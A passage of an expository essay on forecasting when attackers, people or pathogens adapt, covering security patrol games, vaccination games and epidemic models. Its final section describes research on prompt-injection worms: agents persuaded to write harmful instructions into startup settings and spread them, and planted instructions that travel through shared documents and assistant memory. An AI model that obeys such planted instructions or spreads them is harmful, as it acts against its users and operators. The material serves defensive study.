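This protection means higher losses when attackers don't adapt. If they had kept to their 80/20 split, guarding the terminal every day would have led to an average loss of only 0.8 per attack. If s is the chance that the attacker watches and responds, the average loss from guarding the terminal every day is 0.8 + 3.2s, which exceeds the protective schedule's 2.86 only if s is above 64%. Below 64%, the schedule based on the historical split is better, and no compromise between the two schedules beats both. The defender therefore still needs a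 rough probability that attackers will adapt, rather than a forecast of where they will strike.

Attack records also become harder to interpret. If the attacker has to choose without seeing the guard's schedule, then in equilibrium he attacks the car park 71% of the time and the terminal 29%, because any other mix would give the defender a reason to move the guard. The terminal is more valuable but is attacked less often because it has more protection, so an analyst who saw only the attack record might wrongly conclude that attackers prefer car parks.

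Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found a similar contrast in a general budget problem where the benefit at each site grows linearly with spending. The defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good when facing chance events, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when facing an adversary. Neither policy matches the common practice of allocating money proportionally.

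In the airport example, guarding the terminal 71% of the time is proportional to its value, 10 of the 14 points at risk, but only because there are two targets. If a second car park worth 4 is added, the best schedule guards the terminal 67% of the time and each car park 17%, for an expected loss of 3.33. Guarding in proportion to value would cover the terminal only 56% of the time, and the attacker would go there and gain 4.44 on average. If the extra target were instead a shed worth 2, the best schedule would leave it unguarded, because the attacker can already expect 2.86 from either of the other targets.

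### What the defender has to know

Under the 71% schedule, the airport loses an average of 2.86 from an attack on either place, so it can calculate this loss without knowing what the attacker wants.

Knowing the attacker's aims would allow a better schedule, but acting on a mistaken estimate can increase the loss. Suppose the attacker values the car park at 8 because of the publicity, while the airport still loses only 4 there. Guarding the terminal slightly more than 56% of the time is then enough to send the attacker to the car park, and the loss falls to about 2.22. If the attacker actually values the car park at 4, the same schedule sends the attacker to the terminal, with a loss of 4.44. Systems that schedule airport police and air marshals in the United States have used separate payoffs for attacker and defender. One reason, given in *PROTECT* (An, Shieh and colleagues, 2012), is that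 an attacker might welcome the publicity from a failed attack.

The attacker may also see less or more than the model assumes. Some attackers won't spend time on surveillance, and some defences, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe. In a zero-sum game, the best schedule is the same whether or not the attacker can watch. Korzhyk and colleagues proved a similar result for games that are not zero-sum. The Stackelberg schedule remains a best response to an attacker who cannot watch, provided that any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just some of them. Airport checkpoints meet that condition, but an air marshal who has to fly out and back does not. Even so, exceptions to the result were very rare in their experiments, though much more common when the attacker could hit several targets at once.

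An attacker who can check where the guard is each day is a bigger problem. Against this attacker, the 71% schedule loses 4 on most days and 10 on the rest, an average of 5.71, while guarding the terminal every day would lose only 4. Randomising helps only if the attacker has to commit to a target before finding out where the guard is.

The list of targets and methods must also be complete. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, try to make it complete by starting from the asset instead of from intelligence about attackers. They check each part of a site, such as a pipeline or a computer network, against eleven kinds of threat, from explosives to sabotage. This method finds combinations that no informant has mentioned, but it misses any kind of threat that isn't among the eleven.

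### Adversarial risk analysis

David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced adversarial risk analysis in 2009 for defenders who don't know the attacker's payoffs. Like PRA, it assigns a probability to the attacker's choice, but it derives that probability from a model of the attacker's decision. In *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)*, Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) distinguish three kinds of uncertainty. The first is about how an attack will turn out, and the second is about the attacker's goals, beliefs and resources. The third, which they call concept uncertainty, is about how the attacker decides, for instance by calculating an equilibrium or following a simpler rule.

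The analyst usually finds the probability by simulation:

1. Draw one possible set of attacker's values and beliefs from the defender's probability distribution over them.
2. Find the best attack for somebody with those values and beliefs.
3. Repeat thousands of times, and use the share of runs in which each attack comes out best as its probability.

Suppose the airport's defender knows that the attacker values the terminal at 10, but is unsure how much the attacker values the car park and treats every value from 2 to 10 as equally likely. If the guard is at the terminal 60% of the time, the attacker chooses the terminal with probability 58%. If the guard is there 80% of the time, the probability falls to 6%. The defender therefore has a different attack probability for each possible schedule. This is the kind of relationship between policies and behaviour that Lucas wanted economists to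 estimate.

In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua apply the method to a hypothetical decision about whether to put undercover marshals on all flights over the United States. An attempted hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals and 80% of the time without them. The government rates the outcomes as follows.

| | No successful hijacking | Successful hijacking |
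|---|---|---|
| Marshals | 80 | 0 |
| No marshals | 100 | 10 |

The government thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces terrorists who can analyse its decision, and a 20% chance that it faces a group it knows less about. In 10,000 simulated decisions for each, the analytical group attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the other group 39%. The overall probability of an attempted hijacking is 0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39, or 75%. With that probability, using marshals scores 74 on average and not using them scores 46.

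That 75% is only as accurate as the distributions behind it, which still come from experts. In this example, however, it doesn't have to be very accurate, because marshals are the better choice whenever the probability of an attempt is above about 31%, and it is above that even for the less active group.

The terrorists in the example choose without knowing whether there are marshals on board, so their decision depends on what they expect the government to do. The government therefore has to model the terrorists' model of the government, which contains a model of the terrorists, and so on. Conventional game theory ends this regress by assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs and beliefs, or at least their probabilities, and that both sides know this. That is a strange assumption when adversaries conceal information from each other. Rios and Rios Insua instead stop where the government's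 information runs out, treat all possibilities beyond that point as equally likely, and check whether the recommendation depends on that assumption.

Banks and colleagues show that when the attacker sees the defence before choosing, adversarial risk analysis gives the defender the same answer as a Bayesian game, in which the defender assigns probabilities to different types of attacker. Adversarial risk analysis, the newer method, then mainly provides a procedure for working out what the types are and how likely each one is. The answers can differ when both sides choose at the same time.

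### Attackers who make mistakes

Both methods usually assume that attackers pick whatever serves them best. There is some evidence that terrorists weigh costs and benefits. In *How Does Terrorism Risk Vary Across Space and Time?*, Berrebi and Lakdawalla (2007) found that terrorists in Israel from 1949 to 2004 more often struck areas that were easy to reach from their bases or a border, were near symbolic centres of government, or had larger Jewish populations. But this pattern doesn't show that they calculated exactly, or that they changed targets when defences moved. Borders and seats of government rarely move, so a fixed map of risk might have predicted many of the same locations.

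Quantal response is a model of attackers who usually choose well but make mistakes. If U is the attacker's expected payoff from a target, the probability of an attack on target i is

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ) / [exp(λU₁) + exp(λU₂) + …]

The number λ measures how closely the attacker follows the payoffs. At λ = 0 the attacker picks at random, and as λ grows the attacker becomes almost certain to pick the best target.

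At the airport, an attacker with λ = 0.5 is equally likely to choose either target under the 71% schedule, because both offer the same expected payoff. If the defender guards the terminal 78% of the time instead, the car park becomes the better target, but this attacker chooses it only 61% of the time, and the expected loss falls from 2.86 to 2.76. An attacker who never made mistakes would always choose the car park, and the loss would be 3.12. In this two-target example, the defender could therefore gain 0.10 by changing the schedule but risks losing 0.26.

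*A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard* (An, Ordóñez and colleagues, 2013) reports larger gains in a test with eight targets and three guards. Volunteers played the attacker for small sums of money and could see every payoff and the odds of meeting a guard at each target. The researchers tried seven sets of payoffs, with responses from 40 attackers to each schedule. A schedule based on quantal response did better for the defender than one based on perfect rationality in all seven, and the difference was statistically significant in five. A schedule based on prospect theory, a psychological model of how people misjudge gains and losses, also did worse than the quantal response schedule every time.

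These results bear on an older disagreement. McGill and colleagues set the likelihood of each attack according to how attractive it is relative to the others, so protecting one target raises the risk elsewhere. Rios and Rios Insua object to a similar model, which makes the probabilities proportional to the attacker's expected payoffs, because an attacker who maximises expected payoff would certainly choose the best option. Their logic is correct, but the volunteers did not reliably choose the best option, even with all the numbers in front of them. It is unclear whether a terrorist group with months to plan would make as many mistakes as a volunteer playing for ten cents a point.

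Quantal response also does better when patrols don't go to plan. In simulations based on the port of Boston, An and colleagues varied each target's true coverage by up to 10 or 20 percentage points, and the quantal response schedule outperformed the perfect-rationality one at every value of λ they tried. The perfect-rationality schedule makes several targets equally bad for the defender, so a shortfall at any one of them raises the payoff an attacker can expect there. For instance, if other duties cut the airport guard's time at the terminal from 71% to 61%, an attacker who notices can expect 3.9 instead of 2.86.

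Modellers have to choose λ without being able to measure it in terrorists. In An and colleagues' work for Boston, λ = 0.5 gave nearly random attacks and λ = 4 gave nearly perfect ones. Coast Guard experts on terrorist behaviour advised using a broad range, and the researchers chose 1.5 because it did best on average between those limits. This makes λ another stationary parameter. It is probably safer than an attack rate, because a schedule built for 1.5 still works tolerably if the true value is 1 or 3. But an attacker who finds a better planner or does more surveillance will have a higher λ than before.

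### Patrols in Los Angeles and Boston

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a security game called ARMOR in 2007. It randomises the checkpoints on roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols in the terminals. According to *AI for Social Impact* (2020), written by people who helped to build ARMOR, seizures of firearms and drugs rose significantly after its introduction, and internal evaluations led the police to keep it for another ten years. But ARMOR was meant to stop terrorists, and attacks were too rare to show whether it did. Seizures could have risen because patrols were harder to predict, officers searched more carefully, or more people were carrying guns and drugs.

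The US Coast Guard started using PROTECT, which is based on quantal response, in Boston in April 2011. The software chooses which parts of the harbour each patrol visits, what the crew does there and when the patrol begins. An early version treated every target as a separate stop, but this seemed to micromanage the boat crews, so the designers grouped targets into nine areas. One user asked whether the program was faulty, because in 60 days it had scheduled no patrol to start at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. When 60 start times are drawn at random from 24 hours, about two of those hours should never be chosen. The designers had to write a briefing on probability for people who expected random schedules to look more even.

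The evaluation in Boston was more detailed than the one in Los Angeles. Before PROTECT, patrols were scarce on one day of the week and peaked on another, and important areas sometimes got fewer visits than minor ones. Afterwards, the weekly gap disappeared and the important areas got more visits throughout the week. A Coast Guard team that plays the attackers judged that deterrence had improved. Crews also reported some illicit activity in the port, where none had been documented before, although the Coast Guard had added no boats or staff.

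The patrol records are good evidence that the schedule became harder to exploit. The other results are less clear because the mock attackers had also given the crews new patrolling guidance, and An and colleagues credit both changes for the improvement. The Coast Guard considered the trial a success. The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles* reports that New York adopted the system in early 2012 and that the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach followed.

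*Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016) points out that no one can run a controlled experiment on real terrorists. It reports a controlled experiment with a related system that schedules fare inspections on the Los Angeles Metro, and describes this as the largest field evaluation of security games by duration and number of officers. Passengers without tickets are easier to study than terrorists because they are much more common, but they also have less reason to spend weeks watching patrols.

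### Evolutionary games

Evolutionary games drop the assumption that attackers plan at all. Each member of a population follows a fixed behaviour, and members copy behaviours that pay better, so the mix of attackers and defenders changes by selection. (Members of a mean-field game, by contrast, do plan.)

Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics*, apply this idea to AI-assisted attack and defence. Every agent in their model either attacks others or doesn't, and either defends itself or doesn't, which gives four behaviours. An agent compares its payoff with another agent's and copies the other's behaviour with probability

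1 / [1 + exp(−β × (other's payoff − own payoff))]

This is the quantal response formula for two options, with β in place of λ.

An attack costs the attacker an amount k and gains b if it succeeds, and a defence stops it with probability p. Attacking a defended target earns b(1 − p) − k on average, so it stops paying when

p > 1 − k/b

If an attack costs 0.2 and a successful one gains 1, defences have to stop more than 80% of attacks to make attacking unprofitable. If AI tools reduce the cost to 0.05, they have to stop more than 95%. The model represents AI only through changes to values like these.

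The condition is stricter when some targets have no defence and attackers can't tell which. The share of targets with a defence, multiplied by p, must then exceed the same threshold. With an attack cost of 0.2 and defences that stop 90% of attacks, at least 89% of targets need defences. With a cost of 0.05, attacks would still be worthwhile even if every target had those defences.

Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations, in which attackers and defenders coexisted over a wide range of costs and defence strengths when any agent could meet any other. When each agent interacted only with its four neighbours on a grid, agents that defended themselves without attacking others formed clusters and prevailed across much more of that range.

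These simulations are weak evidence. The payoff matrix printed in the paper gives an agent the same payoff whether or not it defends itself, which contradicts the formula above it. If the simulations used that matrix, protection was not the reason defence spread. The paper's two examples of conditions that favour defence also set the cost of an attack at or above its gain, so an attacker would make no net gain even if nobody had a defence. The threshold for p does not depend on the simulations, since it follows from the attacker's payoff.

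The model's formula also gives defenders a net benefit when nobody attacks them, so defending is always worthwhile. Real companies may cut security spending after a few quiet years, which would make attacks profitable again and could produce cycles that this model leaves out. Although the mix of behaviours changes, k, b and p stay fixed, so agents can copy an attack that works but cannot invent one that lowers p.

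## Epidemic models when people, pathogens and attackers respond

"Adversarial epidemiology" has no settled meaning. In *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology*, Su, Das and colleagues (2026) apply "adversarial" to data, because people give health authorities false reports. The phrase could also cover people who change their behaviour as a disease spreads, pathogens that evolve past a vaccine or drug, and attackers who start an outbreak on purpose. Each makes a forecast with fixed rates unreliable, but they change different parameters at different speeds, and not all involve planning.

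### Vaccination and self-interest

If a disease has an R0 of 10, vaccinating 90% of people protects nine of the ten people each case would have infected, so infections stop growing. In general, a fully effective vaccine stops a disease once coverage passes

1 − 1/R0

which epidemiologists call the herd-immunity threshold.

This formula is all a government needs if it can order vaccination. *Vaccination and the theory of games* (Bauch and Earn, 2004) considers what happens when parents decide for themselves. The vaccine's risk to a child stays the same regardless of coverage, but the risk of catching the disease falls as coverage rises. At high enough coverage, even a tiny vaccine risk exceeds the risk from the disease, so a parent who thinks only of their own child declines the vaccine.

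Let v be the perceived risk of the vaccine divided by the risk from catching the disease. In an SIR model with births and deaths, an unvaccinated child's lifetime chance of infection at coverage p is 1 − 1/[R0(1 − p)]. Parents are indifferent when that chance equals v, so voluntary coverage settles at

p = 1 − 1/[R0(1 − v)]

With an R0 of 10 and v at 0.1, this gives 1 − 1/9, or 89%. Ku, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Attitudinal analysis of vaccination effects to lead endemic phases*, report the same figure, and 78% when R0 is 5, where the threshold for eliminating the disease is 80%. When R0 is 10, self-interested parents have no reason to raise coverage from 89% to 90%. That one percentage point matters because the disease dies out at 90%, while at 89% an unvaccinated child still has a 10% chance of catching it at some time.

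Coverage in this formula falls slowly at first as the vaccine's reputation worsens, then collapses. It is 80% when v is 0.5, 50% when v is 0.8, and zero when v reaches 0.9. Bauch and Earn concluded that a rise in perceived risk tends to cut uptake more for diseases that spread easily, such as measles and whooping cough. That is true of a severe scare, which cuts coverage by 89 points at an R0 of 10 but only 44 at an R0 of 2, where fewer people had vaccinated to begin with. A milder scare can have the opposite effect. With v at 0.5, coverage falls by 9 points at an R0 of 10 and by 44 points, to zero, at an R0 of 2. Bauch and Earn also found that coverage is hard to restore after a scare, even if the perceived risk drops a lot.

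Britain had a scare over the whooping cough vaccine in the 1970s, and relatively large outbreaks followed a sustained fall in coverage. Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, used that scare and the later one over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to test a model in which parents learn from one another. The parents in the model respond to the disease, but the perceived risk of the vaccine follows a curve that the modellers supply. The model can therefore describe how a scare unfolds but cannot predict one.

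Smallpox is an awkward case for the theory, because health workers eradicated it although vaccination was voluntary in many places. Perisic and Bauch (2009), in *Social Contact Networks and Disease Eradicability under Voluntary Vaccination*, offer an explanation that drops random mixing. They simulated 5,000 people who had ten close contacts each on average and decided every day whether to vaccinate, according to how many of those contacts were ill. An infected contact had a 2% chance a day of passing on the disease, which killed 30% of those who caught it. The vaccine worked 95% of the time, and people thought it killed one in 1,000. With one contact ill, vaccinating that day avoids a risk of death of about

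0.95 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.57%

at a perceived cost of 0.1%, so the person vaccinates. Now give the same person 100 contacts who are each a tenth as infectious. One ill contact is then a risk of only 0.057%, and the person waits. In the simulations, self-interest produced a ring of vaccinated people around each case when contacts were few, and the outbreak ended quickly. When contacts were many, the infection broke through.

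The shortfall also shrinks when the disease is severe enough. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* argues this for Ebola, which kills about half of those who catch it, so v is close to zero. According to the review *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, experiments and surveys support the free-riding motive, but trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation also affect uptake. So the vaccination game is better at explaining why high coverage is fragile than at predicting the coverage of a particular vaccine. The vaccination rate is the quantity that changes in this game, usually over years. Parents anticipate their child's risk of infection, but they aren't trying to defeat the programme.

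### Distancing

People who stay at home can change the transmission rate β within days. McAdams (2020), in *Economic epidemiology in the wake of Covid-19*, traces the modelling of such responses to economists who studied HIV in the 1990s. These economists argued that because people's decisions about sex affect how the virus spreads, modellers should derive the transmission rate from those decisions instead of fixing it in advance.

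Take a disease with the same rates as the office malware in the earlier SIR example, where infections peaked at about 23% and eventually reached 89% of the population. Now let people cut their contacts as the infected share i rises:

β = 0.5/(1 + 20i)

If people's response halves the infection rate when 5% of people are infected, infections peak at about 5%, and 65% of people catch the disease. But when 0.1% of people are infected, the infection rates with and without this response differ by only 2%. A forecaster who has only the early cases can measure β quite well and still miss the peak by a factor of almost five, because those cases contain hardly any information about how people will respond as infections rise.

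McAdams calls behaviour like this mechanistic, because the current state of the epidemic determines what people do. Other models give people a simple rule of thumb, or have them choose what is best for themselves given what others are doing now and will do later. The last assumption allows for foresight, so that somebody who expects a vaccine next month has a reason to be more careful this month, and β can fall on the day of an announcement, before infections change. A mechanistic model would miss that. It would also miss people growing tired of staying at home, because the 20 in the formula is a stationary parameter too.

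### Pathogens that evolve

Most epidemic models assume that evolution is much slower than the epidemic. In *Forecasting Epidemiological and Evolutionary Dynamics of Infectious Diseases*, Gandon, Day and colleagues (2016) call this assumption "often not tenable", although it works very well for their first example, measles. The virus mutates quickly but has not evolved to escape immunity. A model with the same seasonal pattern of transmission every year reproduces measles in London from 1944 to 1962, including the change from yearly epidemics during the baby boom to one every two years when the birth rate fell. This change came from the supply of susceptible children, which the model already tracked.

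More than 90 types of one bacterium can cause pneumococcal disease, and the conjugate vaccine that Gandon and colleagues discuss targeted seven. After vaccination campaigns, other types replaced those seven. A model with one infection rate for all pneumococcal disease would have treated protection against seven types as protection against every type. Researchers could track this replacement by adding one compartment to the model for all the types the vaccine left out.

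The speed of such a change depends on how much faster one type spreads than the rest:

change in a type's share = its share × (its growth rate − the average growth rate)

Suppose a pathogen has two types, and the one the vaccine doesn't cover starts at 1% of infections. If its daily growth rate is 5 percentage points higher than the other's, it makes up half of all infections after about 92 days. If the difference is half a point, that takes two and a half years. The vaccine or drug helps create the difference, so a measure that works very well against most of a varied pathogen population can also cause the fastest replacement. The change can also reverse. Several countries that cut their use of a drug saw resistance to it fall substantially after some years. Hospitals have often seen much faster declines, because new patients keep bringing in bacteria that the drug still kills.

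Influenza shows how far better modelling can help. One model of flu in Israel matched the record only when it allowed for occasional changes in the virus, but it took those changes as given and so could not forecast from one year to the next. Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig instead used each circulating variant's mutations, and how many people were already immune to it, to estimate how fast it would grow. Gandon and colleagues report that the vaccine strains this method would have picked tracked the virus better than the strains officially recommended for the Northern Hemisphere from 1994 to 2012. That comparison was retrospective, but it suggests that selection is partly predictable. A virus has no foresight, so unlike a human attacker it can't hold a variant back until the vaccine is in production.

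### False reports about masks and vaccines

A forecast can also fail because its inputs are false. Su and colleagues cite a study in Kenya in which 12% of people said they did not wear masks, while observers found that nearly 90% did not. Reports of vaccination are more reliable, with errors of roughly 5% to 15%. Some errors come from poor memory or bad record-keeping, but people also lie to keep a job or avoid a penalty.

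Su and colleagues model lying to a health authority as a signalling game, in which one side sends a message about something only it knows, and the other decides how much to believe it. Each week, people tell the authority whether they are vaccinated and whether they wear a mask. The authority can't check the answers, but it sees how many people are in hospital. If the reports imply fewer hospital cases than there are, the authority trusts the reports less and recommends stronger measures.

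The simulations followed 10,000 people for 26 weeks, with 100 runs of each set-up. The outbreak counts as under control once each case causes fewer than one new case. The weeks when this happened are listed below.

| Who tells the truth | Better start (15% vaccination rate, 15% masking) | Worse start (5% and 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answers | Week 5 | Week 17 |
| Some of those with something to hide | Week 9 | Week 24 |
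| None of those with something to hide | Week 18 | Not within 26 weeks |

From the better start, universal lying delayed control by 13 weeks but did not prevent it. An authority that used neither reports nor hospital counts never gained control from either start.

When everyone claims to be vaccinated and masked, the claims carry no information, so the authority's success in that case comes from the hospital count. The model treats that count as a fixed fraction of infections. If a new variant put half as many infected people in hospital, an authority that didn't know this would think the outbreak was half its true size. The model also assumes that the authority's recommendations raise the true rates of vaccination and masking even when people lie about what they have done. A public that lied out of distrust might ignore the recommendations too, and the results in the table would then be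 too optimistic.

A further test added artificial distortions to real American vaccination and hospital records. The method cut the error in estimated vaccination by about 72% compared with the best alternative when misreporting depended on risk, and by 21% when it was coordinated. It had no clear advantage when errors were random, and it did worse than methods that took the reports at face value when the bias drifted over time. An authority therefore needs some idea of why its data are wrong before it chooses a correction. In this game, the estimates of vaccination and masking can go wrong from week to week even while the disease spreads exactly as before. The people sending reports respond to incentives and to how the authority interprets the reports, but they do not plan a campaign against the authority.

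### Smallpox vaccination after 2001

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States considered vaccinating its population against smallpox, a disease that no longer existed in nature. The benefit depended on whether somebody would release it. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, put the chance of an attack at 1%, the chance of dying from the vaccine at one in a million and the chance of dying from smallpox at 30%. A self-interested person vaccinates in advance, instead of waiting for an attack, roughly as long as

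0.000001 < 0.01 × (chance of catching smallpox after an attack) × 0.3

Uptake stops when that chance falls to about 1 in 3,000. In their epidemic model this happens at 19% coverage, but 47% would minimise total deaths. The voluntary programme leads to about 1 expected death per million people, 54% more than the 0.65 per million at 47% coverage. Both numbers are small because an attack is unlikely.

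No one had data that could distinguish a 1% chance of an attack from a 4.7% chance, but that change in the assumption raises predicted voluntary vaccination coverage from 19% to 60%. About 60% of Americans told pollsters they would take the vaccine.

*Risks and Benefits of Preexposure and Postexposure Smallpox Vaccination* (2003), an analysis from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, found that the probability of attack affected the decision to vaccinate more than any other variable. Even with a 1-in-10 chance of an attack that causes 1,000 cases among 280 million people, one person's risk of smallpox is 1 in 2.8 million, far below the 1-in-100,000 risk of a serious reaction to the vaccine. But a member of a team sent to investigate suspected cases, with a 1-in-2.5 chance of encountering the disease, should accept vaccination if the chance of an attack is above 1 in 16,000.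 This analysis favours vaccination less than the game does, partly because it stops counting when officials discover the attack and gives a case of smallpox the same weight as a serious reaction to the vaccine.

Both studies treat the chance of an attack as an input that does not depend on what the government does. The National Research Council later objected to the same feature in the bioterrorism assessment. The Heritage Foundation's *Public Health and National Security Planning* argued that voluntary vaccination would itself be "a reasonable deterrent" to the use of smallpox. If so, the chance of an attack falls as coverage rises. That gives a government another reason to vaccinate, but it makes free riding worse, since each person benefits from deterrence whether or not they are vaccinated.

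### Switching to another agent

Deterring one kind of attack may lead to another. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that an enemy who knows troops are vaccinated against anthrax can plan to use something else. The vaccine then changes which disease the defender faces, and with it R0, the death rate and the forecast's other disease parameters.

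The vaccine can still be useful despite this substitution. Suppose it blocks one agent completely, half of the attackers who would have used that agent switch to another, and the replacement does 40% as much harm. The vaccine then prevents 80% of the expected harm, compared with 100% if nobody switches. An attacker who had picked the most harmful option available can only switch to a less harmful one. Switching can leave the defender worse off only if the attacker had passed over a more harmful option for some reason, such as cost or habit, and the vaccine removes that reason.

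Cost and habit more often work in the defender's favour. A new agent needs different skills and equipment, and an attacker who has invested in the old one may not be able to pay for a second attempt. If a defence makes biological weapons as a whole look like a poor investment, an attacker may give up the entire programme, including agents the defence doesn't cover. Large programmes are also slow to change direction. Soviet scientists seem often to have specialised in a single microbe, and specialists with a budget to protect may keep working on it after a better planner would have stopped. A small group with no laboratories or careers to protect has less reason to stick with one agent.

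There have been too few biological attacks to measure how often attackers switch agents in response to a defence, so the share who switch is an expert's guess, like the attack probability it modifies. The value of defences that work against many agents, such as protective equipment, air filtration and early detection of unfamiliar diseases, depends much less on this guess. A vaccination campaign is public from the first day, so an attacker with foresight can change plans before the campaign has protected many people, although carrying out the new plan may take years.

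## Contagion models of compromised AI agents

Researchers at IBM began a series of studies applying epidemic models to computer viruses in 1991, when viruses mostly travelled on shared disks. Worms spread much faster because they could copy themselves over the internet. On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to CAIDA, a group that measures internet traffic. Each infected computer tried random internet addresses in search of web servers with a particular flaw in their Microsoft software. This is close to the random mixing that the SIR and SIS equations assume, so a model with a constant infection rate could plausibly describe the worm's spread.

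A model with a constant infection rate and no recovery matched the Code Red worm's spread early in the day, and implied that the worm had reached almost every vulnerable server online by 19:00 UTC. But the worm's scanning declined from 20:00 until midnight, which can't happen in a model where infected computers stay infectious forever. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the decline with a two-factor model. First, people patched, filtered or disconnected both infected computers and ones the worm had not yet reached. Second, the worm's own traffic overloaded some routers and slowed its spread. With both factors included, the model fit the evening's decline and estimated that about 60% of vulnerable servers online were infected at 19:00.

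Infection curves also don't show the choices made by Code Red's programmers. The July 13 version spread poorly because of an error in its random number generator, which the July 19 version corrected. The later version stopped spreading at midnight UTC because it was programmed to, and Zou and colleagues note that a modeller can predict such a stop only by reading the code.

### Constant rates for a worm that persuades

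*AgentWorm* again uses constant rates, this time to model a worm that spreads mainly by persuasion. The worm targets OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents that work for long periods, exchange messages and use tools such as a command line. More than 40,000 copies of OpenClaw were active in April 2026. An infected agent gets another agent to add instructions to a settings file that the second agent reads whenever it starts. The instructions are to carry out a harmful task and to pass the same instructions on to other agents.

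The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network with five language models, three delivery routes and three harmful tasks, running each combination 50 times. A trial succeeded only if the agent saved the worm's instructions, carried out the task after a restart and passed the instructions on. The worm succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials, and the success rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5.

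To project an outbreak, the researchers used an SIS model in which each agent has k = 5 contacts per cycle of interaction and operators clean a fixed share c of infected agents per cycle. If a is the success rate, one infected agent infects ka others per cycle when everyone is susceptible. The model turns both figures into continuous rates:

β = ln(1 + ka),  γ = −ln(1 − c),  long-run infected share = 1 − γ/β

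For Kimi-K2.5, ka is 2, so β is ln 3, or 1.10. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, γ is 0.051, R0 is about 21, and 95% of agents are infected in the long run. At the same cleaning rate, Minimax-M2.5 has an R0 of 32 and a long-run share of 97%. The same formula gives the following long-run shares at other cleaning rates.

| Success rate | 5% cleaned per cycle | 20% cleaned | 50% cleaned |
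|---|---|---|---|
| 22% (Kimi-K2.5, one attempt per target) | 93% | 70% | 7% |
| 40% (Kimi-K2.5, up to three attempts) | 95% | 80% | 37% |
| 84% (Minimax-M2.5, up to three attempts) | 97% | 86% | 58% |

The 5% column hardly changes because 1 − 1/R0 is close to 1 for any large R0. If the worm spreads almost unopposed, a modeller can get the success rate badly wrong and still forecast the infected share well. The forecast is much more sensitive to errors when the defence is good. Suppose operators of Kimi-K2.5 agents clean half of the infected ones per cycle and expect 37% to stay infected. If the attacker makes a modest effort to evade detection and cleaning falls to 20%, the share rises to 80%. Persistence matters even more. At 50% cleaning, an attacker who tries each target up to three times instead of once raises the share from 7% to 37%.

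The experiments measured only one of the three inputs, the success rate. The cleaning rates are assumptions, because no agent removed the instructions by itself in any of 90 trials with five restarts each. The 37% also depends on the conversion to continuous rates. If instead every agent meets five others at random in each cycle, and operators then clean half of the agents that began the cycle infected, about 60% of agents stay infected with the same inputs. With 5% cleaning, both methods give 95% infected.

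The success rate is also an imperfect input, because a worm can spread through an agent that never carries out the harmful task. Kimi-K2.5 agents passed the instructions on in 55% of trials, and using that figure instead of the success rate raises the 37% to 48%. The difference is larger when operators restrict which commands an agent can run. Such restrictions cut the success rate to zero in tests on four models, but agents still passed the instructions on in 70% of trials. A modeller who entered zero would conclude that the worm had died out, when it was still spreading through agents that would do no harm until someone loosened the restrictions.

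The worm's success rate can also fall as it spreads. When agents had to retype the instructions for one another, the wording grew vaguer and the success rate averaged 74% per step, compared with 96% when they passed on an add-on from OpenClaw's marketplace. *AgentWorm* predicts slower spread outside the laboratory, where people may notice odd requests and other messages compete for an agent's attention.

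### When contact limits the spread

In the *AgentWorm* projection, the number of infected Kimi-K2.5 agents roughly triples in the first cycle. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) found much slower growth among assistants that never message each other. Each assistant in its simulations has one user and a private memory, and acts only when that user asks it to read, write or edit something. Users share documents as part of their normal work. An attacker plants instructions in one document, and an assistant that reads it may store them in memory. Documents that the assistant later writes may then carry the instructions to other people's assistants. In the main experiments, infected assistants also sent their documents to an outside service run by the attacker, which restored the instructions' original wording.

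The researchers ran 36 simulations, each with 3 to 12 assistants, twice for each of four models. The attacker's goal spread to an average of 38% of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% using Kimi-K2.6, 85% using GPT-OSS-120B and 98% using DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In three larger simulations, each with 30 assistants and three planted documents, it spread to between 60% and 100% of assistants. Infections in these larger simulations grew roughly linearly, by about one assistant every two time steps.

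Contact with infected documents limited the spread more than the assistants' susceptibility did. A clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the goal 69% to 100% of the time, depending on the model, but only 18% to 55% of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger simulations, nearly every assistant that became infected did so on its first turn or soon after, so the users' schedules largely determined when infections occurred. Given the early cases, a model that makes new infections proportional to the number already infected would have forecast much too steep a rise.

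Thirty assistants are too few to determine the curve's shape, because the middle of an ordinary epidemic curve also looks fairly straight. Each model also ran only once per large simulation. Early in these runs, an infected assistant infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, far below an R0 of 21 to 32. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because R0 assumes that nearly everyone stays susceptible, while an infected assistant in a group of 30 soon runs out of others to infect.

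The averages also hide large differences between assistants. In the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led, directly or indirectly, to 22 of the 30 infections in its run. In another run, a chain of infections paused for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants because its documents were still in circulation. An SIS model of agents has no compartment for documents. It therefore overstates the benefit of clearing an assistant's memory, since the next infected document can reinfect the assistant.

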